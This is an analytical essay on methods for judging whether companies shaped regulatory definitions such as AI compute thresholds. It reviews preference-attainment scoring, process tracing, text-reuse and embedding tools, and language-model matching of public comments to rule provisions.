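Between the white paper and the Act, similarity fell least for the group of papers that concentrated on technical governance, such as standards, certification and risk assessment. It fell more for the group that emphasised rights, and most for the groups that emphasised innovation and industry concerns. Companies and business associations wrote about 70% of the papers in the industry group. If lobbying resources had decided the outcome, one would have expected that group's similarity to fall less.

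Lake's coding is too crude to support much of this. It records which topics a paper covers, but not the paper's position on them. A company asking for lighter oversight and a campaigner asking for stricter oversight can therefore have identical profiles and look equally successful. In one of Lake's own examples, a sentence about informing citizens of the benefits of facial recognition falls under the same theme as a warning about the technology would. Another counts as a statement about markets and competitiveness because it mentions the Catalan Competition Authority. The growth of the governance theme is also suspect, since its keywords include "regulation" and the Act refers to itself as "this Regulation" throughout.

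The thesis also contains two inconsistencies. In the main text, the rules classified about 9% of sentences on average, but an appendix implies they classified roughly half. The caption of the chart comparing the six groups describes negative values as closer alignment with the Act, while the text describes them as losses. The text is probably right, because the chart shows similarity to the Act minus similarity to the white paper.

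Lake acknowledges that similarity doesn't show who caused what, and suggests interviewing officials to find out. He didn't compare the drafts between 2020 and 2024, and the consultation took place before legislators added a compute threshold. The thesis therefore supports only the conclusion that papers about regulatory mechanisms resembled the eventual law more than papers about growth did. A legal filter would produce this pattern, but almost any law would resemble papers about regulation more than papers about growth.

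### What a low success rate can hide

People who think firms bend the definitions can accept that most requests fail, because a company may need only a few successes. Take the earlier example of a model that crosses the 10^25 threshold only if the operations spent on artificial training data count. Suppose its developer sent the Commission 20 requests, 19 for lighter duties on models with systemic risk and one to leave those operations out of the count. If the Commission granted only the last one, the developer's success rate would be 5%. But its model would stay below the threshold, so the duties it had tried to lighten would not apply to the model unless the Commission designated it anyway.

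A researcher might well classify the successful request as a clarification, a type of request that Shapiro found agencies granted more than half the time. Clearer wording is a small change in most parts of a rule, but in a definition it can determine whether the rule applies at all.

Success rates also depend on how much companies ask for. A lobbyist who expects officials to grant half of her request will ask for twice what she wants. If she then gets half, she has everything she wanted, but a researcher may mistakenly score the result as a partial failure.

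The legal filter may favour companies. Lake accepts that participants differ in their ability to write in terms officials can use, and companies were among the most prominent members of the technical governance group, which did best. He also warns that his rules miss the precise legal drafting typical of law firms and business associations, so he may have understated how well industry did. A developer with in-house lawyers can send the Commission a finished sentence on which operations count towards training compute, while a charity with two staff may only manage a paragraph on accountability. If officials choose the developer's sentence because it is workable, the company has written the definition even though officials filtered the submissions as Lake describes.

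Officials can get workable wording from sources other than firms, such as the researchers Erben and colleagues, though even they had talked to employees of AI companies.

Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a definition that moves towards a company's request is a concession or a decision officials would have made anyway. The two sides also disagree about how much shared wording proves and about what happened in particular cases, such as the EU's 10^25 threshold and the American 10^26 threshold. Average success rates from other fields are of little help in settling those cases. Companies can also make their case outside the written record, particularly before a US agency publishes its proposal, when, as Sant’Ambrogio and Staszewski point out, the agency is generally most open to alternatives. If companies do most of their persuading then, the success rate of their written comments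 is a poor measure of their overall influence.

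## When a rule moves toward a firm's request, did the firm move it?

Suppose a draft rule covers models trained with more than 10^22 FLOP, and the final version raises the figure to 10^23. The Commission made a change of this size in its 2025 guidelines, but the actors in this example are fictional. One company had asked for 10^24. A campaign group had been happy with the draft. A second company had wanted no compute test at all, and a panel of experts had advised officials to choose 10^23.

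Political scientists would usually score these actors by preference attainment, |D − P| − |F − P|, with the draft (D), final text (F) and request (P) again written as powers of ten. Dividing this gain by the distance between draft and request gives the share of its wish that an actor attained:

share = (|D − P| − |F − P|) / |D − P|

| Actor | Request (P) | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 24 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1/2 |
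| Campaign group | 22 | 0 − 1 = −1 | Undefined |
| Second company | No compute test | No place on the scale | None |
| Expert panel | 23 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |

The first company and the panel each gained one unit, which was half the change the company wanted and all of the change the panel advised. The campaign group lost one unit, but its share of the change it wanted can't be calculated because the original rule already matched its position, so the formula would divide by zero. The second company doesn't fit on the scale, and a researcher who leaves it out for that reason omits the actor that wanted the biggest change.

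Measured in plain FLOP instead of powers of ten, the first company would have attained only 9% of its wish, since 10^23 is much closer to 10^22 than to 10^24. The choice between gain and share also matters. Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall (2014), in *Measuring lobbying success spatially*, calculated a similar measure both as a difference and as a fraction, and the two versions correlated at only 0.54.

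None of these scores shows who influenced the officials. They may have followed the first company, the panel or neither. Even the campaign group may have had influence, because officials might have gone all the way to 10^24 without it. Dür (2008) argues in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* that influence is hard to measure partly because a group can lose ground and still have prevented something worse. Egerod and Junk have since estimated how much one lobbyist's success depends on what opposing lobbyists do.

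Researchers nevertheless rely heavily on preference attainment. Vannoni (2016) wrote in *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models* that it had come to monopolise research on interest groups without much discussion of what it can and can't do.

### Choosing the starting point

A researcher can measure a company's gain relative to the draft rule or to the reversion point, the situation that would continue if nobody adopted a new rule. Suppose the Commission proposed lowering its systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^24, a company asked for 10^26, and the Commission then kept the threshold at 10^25. The company gained one order of magnitude relative to the draft but nothing relative to the reversion point.

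Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, used the reversion point in a study of 70 legislative proposals the Commission made between 2008 and 2010. They asked Commission officials to place each actor on a scale from 0 to 100 for each disputed issue, which produced positions for 1,043 actors on 112 issues. On tyre noise, for example, manufacturers wanted no reduction in the existing limits (0), which was also the reversion point. Environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all car tyres (100), and the outcome was at about 75. Each side's score is its distance from the reversion point minus its distance from the outcome, so the environmental groups scored 100 − 25 = 75 and the manufacturers 0 − 75 = −75.

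Overall, 65% of citizen groups gained ground, but only 39% of business actors did. These figures count against the view that companies usually get their way, but they can understate business influence. Of the business actors, 36% wanted exactly what the reversion point gave them, so they could lose points but never gain any. If the tyre manufacturers had talked officials down from 90 to 75, they would have had considerable influence and still have scored −75.

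Dür and his co-authors accept that success isn't the same as influence. They argue that if luck were all that mattered, success wouldn't differ systematically between types of actor. But a whole type of actor can be lucky. They attribute the citizen groups' success to the Commission and Parliament often wanting new regulation too, in which case the groups might have done nearly as well without lobbying.

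Business did better where few groups disagreed and where Parliament had a limited role. Both conditions could hold for Commission guidelines on counting FLOP, which Parliament doesn't vote on. The study covered only legislation, though, so it doesn't show how business fares with guidelines.

### Positions from texts and reputations

Interviewing officials about every actor is slow. Klüver (2012), in *Die Macht der Informationen*, instead used computer analysis of consultation responses to study 2,696 interest groups and 56 EU policy initiatives. She argues that lobbying success depends largely on the information supplied by a whole coalition (all the groups that want the same outcome) rather than by any one group. When six companies ask for the same threshold, the formula gives them identical scores, and if Klüver is right, it may make little sense to ask which of them moved it.

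Klüver introduced a program called Wordfish to this field. It compares how often documents use each word and places them along a line, on the assumption that actors with different positions choose different words. It is a poor tool for studying compute thresholds because the procedure in *Interest group influence on EU policy-making* (Klüver 2009) strips out numbers before the program counts the words. A draft with 10^22 and a final text with 10^23 could therefore look identical. More generally, *Poisson Scaling of Interest Group Positions from Text in EU Consultations* describes work by Bunea and Ibenskas which suggests that consultation documents may violate the program's core assumptions. A conference panel, ECPR's *Innovative Computational Methods for Interest Group Research* (2025), took up the criticism again ten years later.

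A simpler method is to survey people about who had influence. Their answers can cover every channel, including private dinners, because respondents can draw on whatever they know. But as Dür points out, these surveys measure reputation. In EU trade policy, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) complained that business had far more influence than they did, while business lobbyists complained about the power of NGOs. Asking outside experts doesn't solve the problem, since they may just repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful. *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics* (Loehr, 2022), a master's thesis on the AI Act's public consultation, used computer-assisted text analysis partly to avoid interviewing the people whose influence it was trying to measure.

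### Comments on the Commission's draft regulations

*Does Access Mean Success?* (Logeart 2024) is the closest large study to the problem of AI definitions. It covers 482 regulations that the Commission adopted itself between 2015 and 2023, without a vote in Parliament or the Council. For each one, the Commission published a complete draft that had already passed internal approval, took comments for four weeks and then adopted a final text. The Commission would normally follow the same procedure if it used a delegated act to change the 10^25 threshold.

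The regulations received 129,153 comments. Most came from individual citizens, but Logeart's main analysis uses the 8,319 from companies, associations, public bodies and other organisations. She isolated the passages that changed between the draft and final text, and used two methods to decide whether a comment had succeeded.

The first method looked for text reuse, counting a comment as successful if it shared a five-word sequence with a changed passage. The second used OpenAI's GPT-4 to list the changes that mattered for policy and each comment's requests, then judge whether the Commission had granted at least one request. The success rate was 29% using text reuse and 13% using GPT-4.

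The lower figure is probably the better one. Logeart's text-reuse measure includes passages the Commission deleted, so a company that quotes a sentence to defend it can count as successful when the Commission deletes it. Longer comments are also more likely to share five words with some passage. In Logeart's estimates, doubling a comment's length more than doubles its odds of success under the text-reuse measure, but raises them by only about 16% under the GPT-4 measure.

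Business associations did somewhat better than companies by either method. Logeart read a sample of the comments that GPT-4 had marked as successful and found that many of the commenters had won exemptions for their own sector, which is the kind of change a company would want in a definition of risky models. The Commission altered about 11% of the binding text on average, but text reuse could connect only about 11% of those alterations to anything a commenter had written.

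The study's main finding is that organisations that had met Commission members or the heads of its departments had 29% higher odds of success than those that hadn't. Logeart matched the two groups' comments on length, complexity, language and type of author, and the 29% figure comes from the most closely matched sample. For a comment with a 13% chance of success, that increase would mean only about a 16% chance. Organisations with only one to three meetings did no better than those with none.

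Organisations with good access might succeed because they write better comments. To test this, Logeart used the change of Commission in December 2019. Organisations that had met members of the old Commission who stayed on were more successful afterwards, but those that had met members who left were not. If comment quality were the whole explanation, it shouldn't matter which members stayed. Logeart concludes that political connections matter more than information or quality. She calls the evidence suggestive, and it rests mainly on one estimate.

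Her matching also leaves out what each organisation asked for. A lobbyist who meets officials regularly can find out what they are willing to change and then request that. The lobbyist would have a high success rate even if the meetings never changed anyone's mind.

To infer causation from a match, Logeart assumes that the Commission would have adopted the published draft if it had received no comments. In the notation for influence, this sets C, the threshold officials would have chosen without the company, equal to D. The assumption is sensible for a draft that has passed internal approval. It fails when officials write the draft with the comments in mind, or when something else changes their plans.

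### Strategic requests, strategic drafts and other causes

A company that privately wants no threshold may learn that officials are considering 10^23 and ask for that figure. If they adopt it, the company gets 100% of what it asked for. A trade association may make a hopeless request to show its members that it is fighting for them, which makes it look less influential than it is.

*Formalizing the Theory*, an appendix to Judge-Lord's work on public pressure, discusses a model by the political scientist Brian Libgober in which officials have known, fixed preferences and groups comment only to change policy. In that model, no group would comment and fail. Real commenters do fail, so they must sometimes misjudge the officials. But when they judge correctly, they ask for changes the officials were already inclined to make, so a high success rate partly reflects good forecasting.

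Researchers can try to infer from a company's business what it really wants. A developer about to train a model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP would presumably prefer a threshold above that. But the inference is risky, because a large developer may want a low threshold for the reason Stigler gave.

Officials can be strategic as well. Potter, in *Writing the Rules of the Game*, argues that US agency staff use notice and comment to advance their own policy preferences. *When Will They Listen?* cites Shapiro's earlier suggestion that agencies may "over-propose", asking for more than they want so that they can look responsive when people object. Officials can also do the opposite. Dür gives the example of EU farm policy, where the Commission is likely to anticipate how farm lobbies will react and adjust its proposals in advance.

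Both tactics defeat the formula. In these two cases a company asks for 10^24:

| | Officials would choose without the company (C) | Draft (D) | Final (F) | Preference attainment | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials over-propose | 23 | 22 | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Officials anticipate the company | 22 | 23 | 23 | 0 | 1 |

If officials propose a stricter rule than they want and later relax it, the company appears to win a concession they had already planned. Officials may also anticipate the company's objection and change the threshold by a factor of ten before publishing the draft. The company has then influenced the rule, even though the draft and the final text are identical.

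Researchers and officials may treat agreement among many actors as a sign that a request had merit, even when the actors are not independent. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) studied US federal rulemaking from 2003 to 2016 and found financial ties between companies and non-profits that commented on rules. The grants were legal but hard to trace, so officials could mistake a funded non-profit for an independent commenter. If a developer and a think tank both asked for a threshold of 10^23, it would be worth checking who paid for the think tank's work.

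Events outside the consultation can also change a threshold. Chips might become so cheap between the draft and the final text that hundreds of small laboratories could train a model above 10^22 FLOP. Officials would then have good reason to raise the threshold even if no company had written to them. More data on what each company requested wouldn't help identify the cause, because every company that wanted a higher threshold would appear to have won.

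The same caution applies to matching texts by computer. Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023) link lobbyists' papers to politicians' speeches this way in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, but they explicitly decline to treat a match as proof of influence.

### Process tracing

In process tracing, a researcher takes a single decision and looks for evidence of each step between the company's request and the final text. The researcher reads drafts, emails and minutes, interviews the people involved, and asks how likely each piece of evidence would be if the company had influenced the decision and how likely if it hadn't.

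Suppose the final rule contains an unusual threshold, 3 × 10^23 FLOP, that appears in only one company's submission. Before noticing this, the researcher thought there was a 0.3 probability that the company had mattered. She judges that the unusual figure would turn up in the rule with probability 0.6 if the company mattered and 0.1 if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it mattered is now

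(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72.

If the figure had been a round 10^23, officials could easily have picked it themselves. Raising the 0.1 to 0.4 for that reason lowers the answer to 0.39, barely above her starting estimate. The result depends on her judgements, but at least a critic can see which one to dispute.

Two kinds of evidence are especially useful for judging whether a company influenced a rule. The first would almost certainly exist if it did, so its absence counts heavily against the claim. For example, the company's submission must have reached officials before they made the change. Researchers call this a hoop test. The second, called a smoking gun, would be very unlikely to exist unless the company influenced the rule. An example is an internal note in which a drafter writes that she took the figure from the company's letter. Failing to find such a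 note means little if officials rarely write them.

Successive dated drafts can supply both. If the Commission's internal draft of 3 May already has the higher threshold and the company sent its letter on 10 May, the letter didn't cause the change, although an earlier meeting might have. If the figure changes between drafts of 9 May and 12 May and officials received nothing else that week, the letter is a likely cause.

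An official's stated reason is also useful, but how useful depends on who gives it and when. Dür quotes an older survey of the field on lobby groups' "claims of impact" and decision-makers' "equally vociferous claims" to be free from influence. A note written at the time is generally better evidence than a recollection years later. An official who admits copying a company's figure is more believable than one who denies it, because the admission is embarrassing.

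Clues also have to be independent. A second independent clue as strong as the unusual figure would raise the probability from 0.72 to 0.94. But a newspaper report that quotes the same submission adds no new evidence, and a researcher who counts it will become far too confident.

Many published case studies rely on weaker evidence. Maria Green Cowles argued in 1995 that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of business leaders, helped bring about the Single European Act, the treaty behind the EU's single market. According to Dür, she relied on the group's access to leaders, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions and the timing of its campaign. We would expect all of this if the group mattered, but much of it would also be likely if governments had wanted a single market for their own reasons.

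Dür thinks process tracing tends to underestimate influence, because much lobbying leaves no record and researchers may take the lack of evidence as a sign that nothing happened. Preference attainment tends to overestimate it. He recommends combining the two, though he admits that researchers must then decide what to do when the methods disagree.

Researchers can also set the bar for influence too high. Dür discusses a case study in which an oil industry forum fought off a European compensation fund for oil spills. The study's author still judged the forum not particularly influential because its successes concerned only technical questions. By that standard, a company that rewrote the rule for counting training compute would have had little influence, even if the new rule took its largest model out of the law's scope.

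### A design that would settle attribution

The simplest way to learn what officials would have done without the companies would be to have them record, before opening the submissions, the text they expect to adopt and why. This would expose over-proposing, provided they were honest.

A randomised version would be stronger. Suppose a consultation covers 40 disputed passages, such as exemptions, counting rules and thresholds. For each passage, a coin toss would decide whether the drafters saw the companies' submissions before or after writing an interim revision. They would read everything before adopting the final text, so nobody would lose the right to a hearing. If the interim revisions moved further towards the companies' requests where drafters had already read them, the submissions caused the difference. Other causes, such as cheaper chips or a planned retreat, would affect both groups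 of passages alike, apart from chance.

No such experiment on AI rules appears to exist, and it would have limitations. Drafters who had already met the companies would know their views regardless of the coin toss. Arguments about one passage could also affect another. With one coin toss per passage, the experiment could measure the average effect of company submissions, but not whether a company caused a particular change, such as the change from 10^22 to 10^23.

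Measuring share prices instead of wording would avoid some of the problems with stated requests. Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, studied the effect of lobbying through changes in companies' share prices in the hours after rule announcements. These prices reflect what investors think a rule is worth to a company, whatever the company asked for. But a compute threshold would barely affect the share price of a company as large as Google's parent, Alphabet, and the method can't be used for developers whose shares don't trade.

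Process tracing with officials' internal drafts is the best available method for a definition they have already adopted. Before opening the files, a researcher should list the rival explanations and estimate how likely each clue would be under each one, because any clue can easily seem convincing afterward. She should also trace every change to the definition, including those no company requested, and every request officials refused. If the files showed that officials had already planned half of the changes companies later requested, a match between a new request and a new threshold would be much weaker evidence of company influence.

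## Can comparing texts show where a definition came from?

Process tracing takes too long to apply to every letter in a large consultation, so researchers often use software to compare the submissions with the draft and final text, and then investigate the matching passages. The simplest programs look for identical words. Later ones compare meanings, and the newest use language models to split a rule into individual provisions and link each one to the comments about it.

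### Identical wording

A text-reuse program cuts each document into overlapping sequences of a few words, often five. It then lists the sequences that appear in both a submission and the new text but not in the draft. Apart from stock legal phrases, two people rarely write the same long sequence by chance.

LobbyPlag, a crowdsourced website from early 2013, compared lobbyists' requests with the amendments that Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had proposed to the EU's draft data protection law, which became the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Crowdsourced lobby exposé shows Internet giants have footprints* (2013) reported that MEPs had copied dozens of amendments word for word from corporate lobby papers. According to Privacy International's *Amazon and eBay lobbyists found to be writing EU data protection law*, more than 25% of the content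 of one British MEP's amendments came directly from such papers.

EDRi's *Lobby groups take CTRL+V of data protection proposal* (2013) lists disputed passages from an opinion by Parliament's Internal Market committee, including a broad definition of "pseudonymous data" that the American Chamber of Commerce and an association of internet providers had proposed. EDRi, a coalition of digital rights groups, warned that the definition would take a lot of problematic data out of the law's scope, much as a higher compute threshold takes models out of the scope of AI rules. But the committee's opinion was only advisory, and the GDPR as adopted in 2016 still treats pseudonymised data as personal data if someone could link them to a person with additional information. A researcher who stopped at the committee stage would have overstated the lobby groups' success.

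Matching words can reveal a source that interviews would miss. Marco Maas, who set up LobbyPlag, told The Independent that his team had asked a German MEP where the wording of one amendment came from, and the MEP didn't know. The newspaper also reported a counter-charge that MEPs leading the privacy campaign had copied suggestions too. A program can only find copying from the documents it is given, so a collection of company letters will make companies look like the only source. It may also be impossible to tell which company wrote a passage first. EDRi points out that large companies lobby in their own name, through their trade associations, and through associations of those associations. Horten (2013), in *EU privacy lobbying amendments*, considered the focus on copied amendments rather simplistic and thought academics should also ask about the politics behind them.

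Text reuse has a more basic weakness for thresholds, because it measures shared wording rather than agreement on a number. Suppose the final rule covers "models trained using more than 10^23 FLOP", and a company had written "we would support a figure of 10^23". The company got the number it wanted, but the two texts share no five-word sequence. A professor who quoted the rule's whole phrase to explain why 10^23 was too high would produce a perfect match.

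Other programs compare successive versions of the same law. *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts* (2016) describes DocuToads, which uses the minimum edit distance, the smallest number of edits needed to turn one text into another. The study compared the Council's, Parliament's and final versions of 20 EU laws and checked the results against amendments that people had coded by hand. Such programs can help researchers find the draft in which a phrase first appeared, which narrows down when someone could have influenced it. However, they count edits without measuring their effect on the law.

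### Topics and meanings

A topic model identifies words that tend to occur together, regardless of their order. If "compute", "threshold" and "parameters" often appear in the same letters, the model treats them as a topic and estimates how much of each letter is about it. A structural topic model also lets these shares vary with facts about the document, such as its author or date.

Ocelík, Kolk and Irion (2025), in *Shifting Battlegrounds*, applied a structural topic model to all the lobby documents from two GDPR consultations, which they obtained through a freedom of information request. Firms first tried to influence what the legislation would cover, and in the second phase engaged with the more specific interests of other stakeholders. If companies lobby on AI rules in the same order, a researcher who starts collecting letters only once there is a detailed draft will miss much of the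 lobbying about scope. But a topic model can't show whether that lobbying worked and, like Lake's keyword rules, is bad at telling opposing positions apart.

An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network produces from a passage, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists by cosine similarity, the measure Lake applied to his themes. Comparing embeddings can match "raise the threshold" with "increase the cut-off", which a search for identical words would miss. But it may also match "raise the threshold" with "do not raise the threshold", since the two phrases are about the same thing.

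Lobbyists and legislators also write in different styles. Suresh and colleagues had a language model read the old and new versions of an article of law and write a sentence that a lobby group in favour of the change might have put in its position paper. They aimed to match these sentences with summaries of real papers, and drew on a dataset of 104,996 amendments to 347 laws. The method may help to find candidate matches, but the model will write a plausible request for every amendment, including those no lobbyist asked for.

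In 2023 the better solution was to train a network for the task. Xing, Hackinen and Carenini (2023), in *Tracing Influence at Scale*, wanted to link comments to the answers that US agencies publish with their final rules, since agencies needn't specify which comment they are answering. Nobody had labelled enough examples to train on. But an answer in one rule can't be a reply to a comment on a different rule, so the researchers had a large supply of certain mismatches. As provisional matches, they paired each answer with the most similar piece of a comment on the same rule. The network then practised on the pairs it found hardest, used what it had learned to choose new ones, and repeated the cycle five times. It converts the similarity s of two embeddings into a probability that they match:

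p = exp(−50 × (1 − s))

A similarity of 0.99 gives a probability of 61%, while 0.90 gives less than 1%.

Seven law students rated the relevance of 160 pairs. The trained network's scores correlated with theirs at 0.79, compared with 0.70 before training and 0.82 for GPT-4. Using GPT-4 on those 160 pairs cost $4.63, a price that would have made it far too expensive for the million or more letters that US agencies receive each year. Cost is no longer much of a reason to train a special network. Researchers have since had a language model judge about two million pairs for $28, which would have cost around $58,000 at GPT-4's 2023 price.

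Xing and colleagues considered word overlap a noisy measure of influence at best. Their matcher is better at finding the agency's answer to a comment, but that answer may well be a refusal, as Love's study of citations showed.

### Linking comments to single provisions

Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) studied US federal rulemaking as a whole in *DOCKET*. Their dataset, also called DOCKET, contains 42.3 million comments, 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received 30.6 million of the comments. The researchers have not yet run their matching on those or on comments from a few other agencies with their own websites. About 71% of the 11.7 million comments to agencies other than the FCC had text that the programs could analyse. For the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has consulted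 on AI, the figure was only 43%.

The process begins by grouping near-identical letters, so that a campaign of 50,000 copies counts once. Language models then split each rule into provisions, meaning single duties, permissions, prohibitions, conditions or exceptions, and each comment into separate claims. This produced about 676,000 provisions and 13.6 million claims. A language model could not compare every claim with every provision, so the matching has three stages:

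1. Embeddings pick out the claims most similar to each provision.
2. A smaller trained network reads both texts of each pair together and scores how likely they are to match.
3. The language model GPT-5 mini judges every pair that scores above 0.20.

On test pairs, the trained network reached an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.49 for embeddings alone. Both false matches and missed ones lower F1, and a perfect score is 1. At six agencies, where there were at most 25 genuine matches to test on, the trained network scored below 0.1.

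The accuracy of the final stage depended heavily on how the researchers worded their instructions. On 274 pairs with known answers, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 67% to 96% when they added to the instructions that a comment opposing a provision still addresses it. They also tested the whole process on the FCC's 2017 net neutrality proceeding, in which the agency, unusually, had cited individual comments by number. The process recovered 88% of about 1,200 known links.

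A link shows only that a comment and a provision concern the same thing. To see whether comments changed the text, the researchers drew 1,000 cases in which a comment matched a provision that the agency had modified or added. GPT-5 mini sorted them into four groups:

| Label | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct uptake | The final rule uses specific wording from the comment that the proposal lacked | 13.8% |
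| Responsive | The agency deals with the concern in its own words | 15.8% |
| Same topic only | There is no sign of influence | 35.0% |
| Opposed | The agency rejected the suggestion | 35.4% |

The labels seem to have some validity. When an agency wrote that it agreed with a comment, it adopted the comment's wording in the rule 74% of the time, compared with 2.6% when it disagreed.

The 13.8% average covers only provisions that were modified or added. It is not the success rate of comments, because it leaves out every request that an agency refused by keeping its text. The average also depends on the mix of modified and added provisions. Direct uptake was 10.8% for modified provisions and 26% for added ones. The sample had four modified provisions for each added one, while DOCKET as a whole has almost six added provisions for each modified one.

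The human check also leaves the true rate quite uncertain. A person reviewed 70 of the cases without seeing the labels and confirmed 80% of the 51 that GPT-5 mini had called direct uptake. The reviewer also found borrowed wording in most of the other 19, which were included as decoys. Spangher and colleagues reasonably conclude that the program doesn't inflate the rate of uptake. But if most of the cases outside the direct-uptake group really contained borrowed wording, the true rate would be above 50%. Alternatively, the reviewer may have been too generous, since the review sheet highlighted the words shared by the comment and the rule.

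In one of the strongest examples in the sample, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed a restricted area for aircraft, and a commenter noted that it would be active on fewer than 36 days a year. The final rule limited activation to 36 days a year. This counts as direct uptake, but the commenter had mentioned the figure to argue that a temporary flight restriction would be more suitable, which the agency did not accept. The comment's phrasing also suggests that the figure was already in circulation, so the agency may have taken it from the same place as the commenter.

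### The EPA audit

Fan and Yao worked on a smaller scale and checked more of their results by hand. They followed 12,243 proposed obligations from 29 rulemakings by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and used a language model to match comments to the obligations they addressed. Of these obligations, 168 received five or more comments each. The EPA revised 69.0% of those 168, compared with 51.5% of the rest.

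In terms of odds (the number revised divided by the number not revised), that is 2.2 against 1.06, a ratio of about 2.1. This doesn't establish that comments cause revisions, because a controversial rule may both attract more comments and change more throughout, including in parts nobody wrote about. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the odds ratio fell to 1.54, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.87. A ratio of 1 would mean no association, so the data are compatible with no association and also with quite a strong one.

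Their most useful result for studying definitions concerns the tool they used to classify changes, which compared the embeddings of the proposed and final versions of each obligation. The tool classified an obligation as unchanged if the similarity was 0.95 or more, editorially changed if it was 0.85 to 0.95, substantively changed if it was 0.55 to 0.85, and dropped by the EPA if it was below 0.55.

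Fan and Yao then classified 150 obligations themselves, working independently and without seeing the program's answers. They counted a change as substantive if a regulated company would have to behave differently. They agreed well on which changes were editorial and which were substantive, with a kappa of 0.816, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program's kappa with their final answers was only 0.137. It had classified 58 of 116 much-discussed obligations as editorial changes; after correction, the count was 15. The program mostly mistook substantive changes for editorial ones, because the EPA had changed what companies must do while keeping most of the words.

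A technical setting made almost as much difference. The program classified 61.8% of obligations as modified when it required an obligation to stay in the same numbered section, and 27.4% when it didn't. The results differ because the EPA often renumbers sections that it otherwise keeps.

The audit provides little evidence about companies in particular. The public data omit the names of commenters' organisations, so Fan and Yao had to guess from each comment's title whether an organisation or an individual wrote it. Under their looser method, organisations dominated the comments on 87% of the editorial changes and 57% of the substantive ones. Under a stricter method, organisations were in the majority on only four obligations, too few to compare.

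### Why definitions are the hardest case

Take a fictional draft rule that covers any model "trained using more than 10^22 FLOP and able to generate text". Six models are on the market:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 10^21 | Text |
| B | 3 × 10^22 | Text |
| C | 6 × 10^22 | Text |
| D | 8 × 10^22 | Weather forecasts |
| E | 4 × 10^23 | Text |
| F | 2 × 10^24 | Text |

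The draft covers B, C, E and F. Officials could revise it in several ways:

| Revision | Size of the edit | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Change 10^22 to 10^23 | One character | E, F |
| Change "and" to "or" | One word | All six |
| Rewrite as "capable of producing written language, provided that its training required a total of over ten sextillion arithmetic operations" | Nearly every word | B, C, E, F |

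A program that measures how much the wording changed would rank the long rewrite first, although the rewrite has no effect. The program might well detect no change in the new exponent, even though it exempts half the models the draft covered.

Many research tools also discard definitions before comparing texts. DOCKET's language model looks for duties, permissions and similar provisions, so it may skip a sentence that begins "'Frontier model' means". If DOCKET does pick up a changed definition, one available label is "definition clarified", which the instructions list under "no burden change". Fan and Yao leave out passages that only restate a definition. These choices are reasonable for most purposes, because a definition doesn't itself require anyone to do anything, but they are wrong for a study of whom a rule covers.

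Numbers can also disappear from the submissions. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) built a system for EU consultations and tested it on 4,322 submissions about the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law. A language model lists the topics in each submission and must support each one with an exact quotation. The researchers found 99.1% of the quotations in the source text. Readers can now check which sentence supports a result, which is an advance on earlier work that sorted 830 responses on the AI Act and two other digital laws into clusters.

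But the system first gives each paragraph from an attached document a score, and the language model generally reads only those that reach 0.50:

score = 0.55 × length + 0.45 × letters − 0.35 × digits

Each component runs from 0 to 1. A paragraph with 0.6 for length, 0.7 for letters and 0.5 for digits would score 0.645 without the penalty but 0.47 with it, and so could be skipped. A company's table of proposed thresholds might be skipped for this reason. Bertaglia and colleagues keep a record of every skipped paragraph, so a researcher who knows about the problem can read them.

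### A coding procedure for thresholds

When comparing versions of a definition, it is better to look at what each one covers than at how it is worded. The procedure below is slow, but a researcher needs to apply it to only a few sentences.

1. **Record the parts.** For the draft, the final text and each request, write down the number, the unit, whether the test is "more than" or "at least", which operations count, and any exceptions. Note whether crossing the line triggers duties or only a presumption.
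2. **Write out the logic.** If there are several tests, record whether a model must pass all of them or just one. "Compute above 10^22 and (text or images)" covers different models from "(compute above 10^22 and text) or images".
3. **Fix a list of models.** Choose it before reading the submissions, and include models that developers could plausibly train in the next few years. Outsiders often have to estimate training compute, so give a range for each model and count those that might fall on either side of the line separately.
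4. **Count the models covered before and after.** List the models that enter and leave, along with their developers.
5. **Match the requests.** Apply each requested definition to the same list, and see whether the final text is closer to it than the draft was.

The last step is a version of preference attainment that counts models instead of powers of ten. The distance between two definitions is the number of models that one covers and the other doesn't:

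gain = distance(draft, request) − distance(final, request)

Suppose the final rule in the example sets the threshold at 10^23. A company that asked for this threshold would have a gain of 2 − 0 = 2, because the draft differed from its request on two models, B and C, and the final rule differs on none. A researcher can score a request to replace the compute threshold with a test of dangerous abilities in the same way, if someone has run the test on the listed models, even though that request can't be placed on a scale of powers of ten.

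The total can still hide what a company cared about. Suppose the developer of model B had used 2.5 × 10^22 of its 3 × 10^22 FLOP to generate artificial training data, and had asked officials to keep the threshold at 10^22 but not count those operations. Its request would have covered C, E and F. That differs from the draft on one model (B) and from the final rule on one model (C), so the gain is zero. But the final rule does not cover model B, which is presumably what its developer wanted. A researcher should therefore also report what happened to each company's own models.

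Searching for shared wording makes sense only after this. If a company's letter and the final rule contain the same unusual exception, that is a good reason to begin process tracing.

### What validation to demand

A program can do well on ordinary provisions and still miss a tenfold change in a definition's threshold, so its overall accuracy is of little use here. Researchers should test it on definitions they have altered themselves, for example by changing an exponent, turning an "and" into an "or", or reversing an exception. They should also include long rewrites that keep the meaning the same.

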